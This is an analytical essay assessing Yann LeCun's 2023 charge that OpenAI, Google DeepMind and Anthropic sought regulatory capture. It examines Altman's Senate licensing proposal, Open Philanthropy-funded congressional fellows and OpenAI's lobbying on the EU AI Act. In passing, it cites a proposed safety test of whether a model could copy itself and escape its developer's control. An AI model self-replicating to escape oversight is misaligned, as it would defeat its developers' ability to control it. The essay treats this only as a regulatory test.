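# Were Frontier AI Labs Seeking Regulatory Capture? Assessing the 2023 Charge

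## What LeCun alleged and what would make it true

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of three rival firms of attempting "regulatory capture". He named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Regulatory capture roughly means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. LeCun claimed the three men were playing up the dangers of AI so that governments would write rules only a few large companies could comply with.

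Governments were then only starting to decide whether to regulate the most capable AI systems. In May 2023, several hundred researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* notes that all three chief executives signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun, also signed. LeCun published his post on 29 October, three days before the British government's summit on AI safety was due to open.

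LeCun was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, in an exchange that DailyAI reproduces. Tegmark had thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for seeing that nobody could refute the arguments for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He listed Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the people who made those arguments. Reusing Tegmark's phrase, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". By contrast, he said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research and development.

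NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* quotes LeCun's warning that, if the campaigns worked, the inevitable result would be another kind of catastrophe, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He predicted that open-source AI would be "regulated out of existence" and that a few firms on the West Coast of the United States and in China would own the platforms through which people get their information. By "open source" he mostly meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run and which their makers cannot recall. Meta's Llama was among the best known.

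Ten days earlier LeCun had told the *Financial Times* that advocates of regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. On 1 November he wrote that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance. He objected to regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". That is an objection to compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.

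### Four claims to check

The charge runs together several assertions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

- (a) The three firms were lobbying heavily.
- (b) They wanted rules that would shut out competitors and open-weight models.
- (c) Their warnings of catastrophe served that end.
- (d) The effort would succeed, and a few companies would end up in control.

Lobbying registers and meeting logs can settle (a), and the overall figures favoured LeCun. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. But those figures cover the whole industry, including Meta, and LeCun had said that these three were *the ones* doing the lobbying.

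The evidence on (b) is what each firm asked governments to do. In May 2023, for example, Altman suggested to the US Senate a licensing regime in which developers would need government permission to build or release certain models and could later lose it. Such a regime could eliminate the most capable open-weight models without anyone proposing a ban. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can do very little about copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator that insists on being able to withdraw a model may therefore refuse to license an open one. Anthropic's 2026 statement, quoted by Willison, that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" can be true without settling (b).

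The big laboratories had at least a motive. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher warned that open-source developers had been "quietly eating our lunch", with models faster and easier to customise than those of Google and OpenAI. The memo is only one researcher's view and doesn't establish any company's lobbying strategy, but it makes it harder to say that the laboratories had nothing to gain.

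Claim (c) has a mild reading, that the warnings were useful to the lobbyists whatever the people who gave them believed, and a harsh one, that the executives did not believe what they were saying. The economic historian Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the mixture of sincere and self-interested support. Baptists backed bans on the sale of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, bootleggers backed them because a ban was good for trade, and the Baptists' sincerity gave the bootleggers cover. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in an essay discussed in Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023).

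LeCun sorted people this way. He told Hinton on 31 October that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business. The same day he praised Meta as the one Big Tech company "not lying about AI existential risk", implying that the others were lying. This harsher charge is much harder to prove, because it requires evidence of what the executives thought, such as private documents or what they said about the danger before they had products to protect. In November, in a post preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, he endorsed another user's "recipe" for capture, which began with frightening an uninformed public, moved on to recruiting true believers, and ended with the government removing the competition.

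The remaining claim, (d), is a prediction, and the test is which laws passed and who now controls the technology. If a few firms control it, LeCun would be right only if regulation caused at least a good part of that concentration, because training the largest models costs so much that the market might narrow to a few firms without any regulation.

### What counts as capture

Most people who talk about capture in AI mean the model that the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. In that model, as Wei and colleagues describe it, established firms support strict regulation, such as a licence requirement, because it keeps new firms out. Suppose that compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but it may be all the money a start-up has. The large company still comes out ahead if the rule removes rivals who would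 have cost it more than $5 million. That October, Aswin Prabhakar, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told TechNewsWorld that large firms have the capital and staff to absorb compliance costs, and that the disparity "creates a moat" around them. LeCun alleged this form of capture, in which regulation works as a barrier to entry.

Later scholars widened the term. Drawing on that literature, Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. If AI companies lobby hard for a safety rule and the rule serves the public, they have had influence, but this is not capture. Legislators often need what companies know, and some industry participation is desirable. A bad law that legislators write without industry's help is a policy failure, but it is not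 capture either. So proving (a) alone would not establish LeCun's charge, and neither would proving that some AI law was bad.

Under the wider definition, companies also capture regulation when they use their influence to get a law softened, narrowed or dropped, provided that the public is worse off. Most of the 17 policy specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about this form of capture than about the form LeCun alleged. Evidence that one of the three firms had worked to water down a law would count against (b), since a firm that wants regulation to burden its competitors does not usually ask for less of it. But the same evidence could support a charge of capture in the wider sense. That charge could also apply to Meta. In November 2023 LeCun, along with executives from Meta and several venture capital firms, signed an open letter asking President Biden not to hinder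 open-source AI. He also endorsed the view of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, that the EU should regulate AI products and not the underlying technology.

The hardest part of the definition is "the public interest". Wei and colleagues note that scholars of capture count both catastrophic safety incidents and monopolistic markets as outcomes against it. A strict AI licensing regime might lower the chance of a catastrophe but leave four companies in control of the industry. Anyone who agrees with Hinton that the danger of extinction is real may accept that trade-off. LeCun, who called the disaster scenarios "preposterous", sees only harm in such a regime. People therefore cannot settle whether a strict rule amounts to capture without taking some view of the risk it is meant to reduce, so the capture charge depends on the argument about extinction that it seems to avoid.

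Under the two-part definition, an attempt at capture becomes capture only once the outcome exists. In October 2023 there was hardly any outcome to cite. Wei and colleagues observed that as late as early 2024, no regulation of general-purpose AI was in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. They caution that accusations of capture made while a debate is still going on can be premature and confusing. LeCun was more careful about the difference between attempt and success than some who repeated him. He wrote "attempting" and made his prediction of catastrophe conditional, so his charge is one of attempt, (a) to (c), along with a forecast.

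Proving that someone attempted capture requires different evidence from proving that they achieved it. The definition of achieved capture doesn't include motive, so entirely sincere executives could achieve it by persuading a legislature to adopt a rule that happened to suit them and hurt everyone else. Because an attempt requires an aim, LeCun's version depends heavily on (c), and he needs something closer to its harsh reading than to its mild one.

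### Denial and support

Hassabis responded in a CNBC interview on 31 October. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, and he denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He said regulation was needed to address three kinds of risk. The first was near-term harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and bias. The second was misuse by bad actors, which he called a question about "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". The third was the longer-term problem of keeping control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every task. He wanted the discussion to start early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

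A denial from the accused is weak evidence by itself, and NBC Chicago, which carried the interview, adds that DeepMind was then closely advising the British government ahead of the summit. The middle item on Hassabis's list, worry about proliferation and access, is more telling because it is the ground on which a government would restrict open-weight models. The worry may be honest and correct. But in raising it, Hassabis accepted a premise that could lead to the rules LeCun feared, even as he disputed LeCun's account of his motives.

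Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, sided with LeCun. In an interview published on 30 October, he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists were using that fear as a weapon. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called the licensing of AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea", though he said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

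Ng had worked inside one of the companies and had once taught Altman, so his claim carries some weight. But he offered no documents and, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) pointed out, named no firms. Ng (2023) was more measured in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter that week. He did not doubt that many people who worried about extinction were sincere, and he attributed the push for licences to "some lobbyists for large companies". That is the mild reading of (c) and much of (b). Ng also had a stake, since he runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI start-ups, the kind of company that a licence requirement would hurt. He repeated the charge a year later in a Halloween letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, writing that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors.

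Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which he called a data point that did not fit the "conspiracy theory." This refutes the crudest version of the charge, in which all talk of extinction is corporate marketing. It does not rebut the charge against Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who had not left their companies, and LeCun had never grouped Hinton with them.

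### Meta's stake

LeCun was also involved in the policy debate. On 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before the post, he testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the senators, "At Meta, we believe it is better if AI is developed openly", and not "behind closed doors by a handful of companies" (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He said that instead of dozens of firms each building their own models, an open model "creates an industry standard", as the internet had done. He acknowledged that not every model can or should be open, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and safety testing.

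Companies that supply an industry standard tend to profit from it. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* compared Meta's likely aim to Google's with Android, the free phone operating system, which was to give the platform away, attract developers, and earn money from the services around it. A rule that made open-weight models illegal or impractical would have ruined that plan but not OpenAI's, which was to sell access to models kept on its own servers. Wei and colleagues cite LeCun among the corporate figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

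LeCun's job at Meta matters most when his word is the only evidence. When he says that his competitors are lying about what they believe, listeners have to consider that he works for a company that would like people to think so. His job matters much less when there is a public record. If a firm asked a government for a licensing regime, that remains true no matter who pointed it out or what he stood to gain. Readers who dismiss LeCun because Meta profits from open models would also have to dismiss Altman's warnings because OpenAI might profit from closed ones, and would then know nothing about either the risk or the lobbying.

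Some evidence suggests that the conviction was his own. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun has since said that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and that he argued vehemently for it before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. If so, he helped make the company's policy rather than merely reciting it. He left Meta at the end of 2025, and by March 2026 his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, had raised $1.03 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In a talk at the United Nations that year, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he still argued that only open platforms could preserve cultural diversity and democracy. His new company is also open source, so he still had an interest in the argument. But he no longer had Meta's business to defend, and Meta had by then become more closed itself.

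## Altman's licensing proposal and the funded fellows in Washington

OpenAI asked for a licensing regime on 16 May 2023, five months before LeCun's post, when Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. His testimony is the best evidence for claim (b), that the laboratories wanted rules that would shut out competitors. Its strength depends on who would have needed a licence and what a licence would have cost them.

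### How a licence can keep competitors out

Most of the cost of holding a licence is fixed. A developer has to pay lawyers, testers and outside auditors, and their bills aren't much smaller for a developer with few customers. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $100 million in revenue, which may be more than its whole profit, but only 0.1% for a firm with $10 billion. If the small firm gives up and half of its sales go to the large one, the large firm gains $50 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 20%, that adds $10 million in profit, enough to cover the cost of its licence.

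A compute threshold changes the result. Suppose only models trained with more than $100 million worth of computation need a licence. The small firm can't afford to train one, so it pays nothing, while the large firm still pays its $10 million. The rule now slightly favours the small firm. A challenger needs a licence only once it has raised enough money to train a model above the threshold, and the licence then costs less than a tenth of what it spent on computation.

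For a well-funded challenger, delay and refusal are bigger obstacles than the fee. An established company can keep selling its last approved model while it waits for a decision on the next one, but a newcomer may have nothing comparable to sell. The rule will also begin to cover smaller firms if the price of computation falls and the regulator doesn't raise the threshold. If the price halves every two years, the amount of computation that cost $100 million costs $25 million four years later.

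Above the threshold, developers of open-weight models would have the hardest time meeting the conditions of a license, whatever their size. They could not recall copies of a released model, and other likely conditions also assume that the developer hosts the model. Altman told the senators that OpenAI monitors how people use its systems and can detect someone generating misleading tweets in bulk. A developer cannot do that when people run the model on their own machines. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer behaves as it did when the regulator tested it.

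### What Altman asked for

Altman was cautious in his written testimony, referring to safety requirements that might involve licensing or registration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). Registration can mean no more than telling the government what one is doing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that he grew firmer under questioning.

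John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for the rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave him three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- Each model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
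- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people. Kennedy had invited the offer, but an agency staffed on the advice of a company it licenses is close to what people who study capture worry about.

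Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a federal commission's approval. He asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence too. "Yes," Altman said. "We've been calling for this." Altman also agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence.

Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat who could not picture a scheme broad enough to cover the technology, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where a law should draw the line, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested two abilities that might trigger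 it: changing people's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers with less capable models would work under "a different framework".

When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American companies and let China overtake them, and might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google, and on the few others in the lead.

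So Altman had described the mechanism behind LeCun's charge before LeCun made it, and said he wanted to avoid it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry who testified beside him, called this "regulatory capture" and warned of a scheme that achieves nothing except "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Marcus wanted a safety review like the one new drugs go through, and did not argue against licences. He said he fully agreed with Altman's answer, and later told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Marcus had no reason to flatter Altman, but one man's impression can't settle whether the executives believed their warnings.

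The senators also raised the danger of regulatory capture. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger", and that companies would outmaneuver an agency without money and scientific expertise.

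IBM was less keen on a new agency. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and build on existing regulators, a position close to LeCun's. She told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was needed, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence, and under later questioning she agreed that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency. IBM could easily have afforded a licence, and if licensing favoured big companies in general, IBM might have been expected to welcome it. But IBM sold AI mainly to other businesses and had less to gain from a barrier around the most capable models, so its position suited it as well as Altman's suited OpenAI. The leading laboratories also disagreed among themselves, since Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected to licensing.

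### How far the exemptions go

Altman's exemptions rule out the crudest version of the charge, that his company was trying to crush start-ups with paperwork, since a company with that aim would hardly ask the Senate to spare them. His plan corresponds to the version of the invented example with a threshold, where the small firm pays nothing.

They do much less for the rivals LeCun had in mind. Altman offered to leave open-source developers alone as long as their models were less capable. A company that wanted to release an open-weight model as good as OpenAI's best would have needed a revocable licence, which it was unlikely to get. A free model of equal quality is about the most damaging competitor a company selling access to a closed model could face.

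The capability test was also loosely worded. "Influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" may describe what systems already on sale in 2023 could do. At the same hearing, Marcus had cited a paper reporting that language models with built-in opinions shift their users' views. Read literally, Altman's criterion could therefore have covered the models that he had told Hirono did not need a licence. He had asked Ossoff for time to send a considered answer, so it would be unfair to treat his wording as a finished plan. But someone would have had to work out the details, and the companies with the most technical staff in Washington would have had a lot of influence over them.

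Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Altman whether he worried that so few companies might control the technology. Altman expected only a small number to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required, and saw both "benefits and danger" in that. One benefit was that a government would have fewer companies to monitor. This is an honest argument about safety, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which is one of those companies. His answer also bears on the forecast in claim (d), because he predicted concentration with or without a licence.

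Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told the Los Angeles Times that legislators should ask how any company's proposal would affect its profits. Altman's proposal would have cost OpenAI money and caused some delay, and it might have protected the company from open-weight rivals at the frontier. He told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which removes the simplest financial motive, but he could still have wanted his company to win, as chief executives ordinarily do. The testimony proves that he asked for a rule that might protect OpenAI, but not that protection was his reason for asking. OpenAI's white paper to EU officials, which sought lighter treatment, also makes it harder to explain the company's aims with a single motive.

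### The Horizon fellows

Altman made his case in public, but on 13 October 2023 Politico described a less visible route to the same legislators. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

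The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- to two-year placements. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the first class. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, another of the couple's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

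The fellows were well placed to influence AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and Lazzaro reports that each of the three senators had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Five weeks before Politico's story, Blumenthal and Hawley had published a plan for AI licensing.

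Open Philanthropy also had close ties to two of the laboratories that LeCun accused. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) notes. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit, so the grant came with no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and served until 2021. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

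The fellows were one part of a larger effort. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) put Open Philanthropy's spending on the risks of future AI at more than $330 million and described several new policy groups, some of which wanted limits on advanced models. Most of the groups were linked to effective altruism, a movement that counts preventing an AI catastrophe among its priorities. Licensing also had support in this network. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. According to CSET, its executive director told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to "license AI software".

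Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House, told Politico that limits on who may work on risky AI would favour the companies already ahead.

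Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their host offices decide what the fellows work on, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that some people who leave the big AI companies become their critics. His account is a good answer to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a weaker answer to a worry about selection, because a funder need not instruct people who already agree with it. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and a source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. By the newspaper's count, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

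Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, answered the economic point. He argued that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so give an advantage to start-ups and researchers whose less dangerous systems fell outside the rules. He is right about firms that stay below the threshold, and the arithmetic above supports him. Venkatasubramanian's argument is stronger for firms trying to cross it, particularly with an open-weight model. Which of them is right about the market as a whole depends on where the threshold is set and whether firms below it need to cross it to compete.

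Politico's reporting shows that people worried about catastrophic risk had access to the offices writing AI rules, and that their funder had financial and family ties to two laboratories. It does not show that a company directed any fellow or that any fellow wrote the licensing plan. Stretton's phrase about the industry's staffers goes too far, since a foundation paid the fellows and most had not come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Blumenthal also hardly needed a fellow to suggest licensing, because he had heard Graham and Altman agree on it in May.

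The policy work that the Washington Examiner could document concerned exports of advanced chips to China, not licensing. The newspaper describes one fellow who supported export controls at a House committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. It also points to a 2025 bill that would give American buyers priority for the best chips. The bill came from Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, and his office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. Such a bill hurts chipmakers that sell abroad but doesn't keep an American start-up from competing with OpenAI.

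In December 2023 Politico reported on a programme that took money from the companies themselves. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that five AI companies were supporting an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme that had placed six fellows in Senate offices. Best of AI's *Key Congress staffers in AI debate are funded by tech giants*, a digest of the same story, names Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and IBM as partial funders. Stretton's description fits this programme better than it fits Horizon. However, IBM had shown in May that the five companies did not all want the same thing.

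Critics of both programmes mainly feared that attention to distant catastrophes would distract Congress from regulating biased and inaccurate systems. Such rules would have restrained the companies immediately. If the critics were right, the fellows contributed to regulatory capture through weak rules, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun alleged.

### What became of the licensing framework

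Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. Its first element was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes its scope as covering "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 since March, so the senators had gone further than Altman, who had told Hirono that current models did not need a licence. This counts against the view that OpenAI dictated the plan, though a licence requirement at the level of GPT-4 would also have applied to every rival trying to catch up.

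Senator Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said at a hearing the following week, according to a statement from his office. Congress never enacted the framework.

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the nearest successor, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The results would help the department design a permanent evaluation system. The bill keeps the threshold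 and the tests from Altman's 2023 list but drops the licensing agency. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since.

The two senators have also followed the route Hawley preferred in 2023, which was to let people sue AI companies. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill they introduced in July 2025 to allow suits over the use of people's data and creative work. In 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill of theirs that would ban AI companions for children.

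Industry lobbying may have contributed to the wider failure. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before, and that both lawmakers and lobbyists credited the campaign with the lack of movement on AI bills. Lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate their success, and Congress can fail to act without being lobbied. But if the account is right, the industry's influence worked against new rules, including the kind Altman had requested, which he opposed by the time he testified again in 2025.

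The US got something like a licensing system anyway in June 2026, without a statute. Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and that OpenAI's next model then had to wait for government approval.

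## OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels and the positions of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2023 the European Union was much closer than the United States to passing a law that would bind OpenAI. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses and, of those it allows, puts the strictest duties on uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must explain how it works, keep records of what it does, and make sure people can oversee it. General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem or screen an applicant.

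OpenAI tried to keep its models out of the high-risk category. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that Time obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022 and, according to the Commission's record, worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". That September, the company sent a seven-page white paper of suggestions to officials at the Commission and the Council, where the EU's member governments negotiate.

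### What OpenAI asked for

Perrigo's article appeared on 20 June 2023, six days after the European Parliament approved its version of the Act. That version was Parliament's position for a last round of negotiations, although Perrigo calls it the final text. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 differs from Parliament's version.

The white paper's main request concerned a draft by the French government, which had chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. The draft exempted providers of general-purpose systems if they ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would encourage companies to "turn a blind eye", because only companies that studied misuse would have such reasons. It proposed exempting any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people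 might misuse the system, and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

The objection is a good one, but the remedy would have let companies judge their own precautions. The condition would also have been easier to meet for OpenAI, which told the officials that it reviewed sign-ups and stopped repeated abuse, than for open-weight developers, who cannot monitor their users. "Reasonable" might have been interpreted to include whatever precautions an open developer could take, but the condition OpenAI suggested while asking for lighter treatment still suited closed models.

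Parliament's June text put "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large quantities of data, in a separate category with fewer duties, rather than treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. According to Perrigo, providers had to prevent the generation of illegal content, disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, and assess risks. OpenAI told him it supported the new category.

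The 2024 Act regulates general-purpose models separately, in two tiers. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document their models, though many open-weight developers are exempt from documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. So OpenAI avoided the high-risk label for its models but became subject to a compute threshold, the kind of rule LeCun objected to.

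OpenAI also wanted Parliament to drop an amendment on content that passes as human-made. Two parliamentary committees had proposed classing a system as high-risk if it generated text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or convincing fake recordings of real people. OpenAI pointed out that this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E high-risk regardless of their use. It suggested relying on another article of the draft, which required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI or its output. Parliament's June text left the amendment out, and the 2024 Act takes the approach OpenAI preferred, with duties to mark AI-generated content and disclose deepfakes. Legislators had a reason to drop the amendment that was unrelated to OpenAI's profits, since read literally it would have covered almost any program that writes well.

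Under the draft, a provider that substantially modified a high-risk system had to reassess whether it complied with the Act. OpenAI also asked for an exception for changes that made a system safer and that nobody could reasonably expect to do harm. If such a change did cause harm, the provider would have to undo it and go through a new assessment. The company admitted in a footnote that the rule might not apply to it, since it mainly supplied general-purpose systems, but said that it or its customers might build high-risk applications. Parliament's June text instead exempted changes that a provider had foreseen in its initial risk assessment. The 2024 Act has a similar exemption but no general exception for safety updates, so OpenAI got only part of what it wanted.

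OpenAI's last request was about hiring and education. It agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it makes employment decisions or is the main basis for them. But one of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, which the draft's phrase "advertising vacancies" might have covered. Similarly, a tool that drafts exam questions for teachers might have counted as "assessing students". OpenAI proposed new wording that focused on systems that materially affect someone's prospects. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that an exemption added afterwards "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The 2024 Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but never if it profiles people. OpenAI's examples are harmless enough, but tools that officially only assist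 are a problem when the person in charge nearly always accepts their suggestions.

In the white paper, OpenAI asked for less regulation but also supported a quick procedure for adding new uses to the high-risk list, along with one for removing uses that had proved safe.

### Did the lobbying work?

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read the white paper and told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." She said that OpenAI, like many large technology companies, had used arguments about public benefit to "mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation".

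She was right about the outcome, at least on the high-risk label and the amendment. It is harder to say whether OpenAI caused it, because more powerful players wanted much the same. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had both told EU officials that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. The American government agreed, warning in a paper on the Council's September 2022 draft that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

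OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after sending the white paper. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament then had to take the product into account, and by June 2023 it had given the makers of such models specific duties. OpenAI's requests probably helped shape some of the wording, but nobody can separate their effect from that of other parties' requests.

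The industry as a whole had access. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives figures in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). Companies and their representatives accounted for 66 per cent of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22. For senior Commission officials, the share was 86 per cent. We cannot tell from these counts what anyone said or whether it changed a vote.

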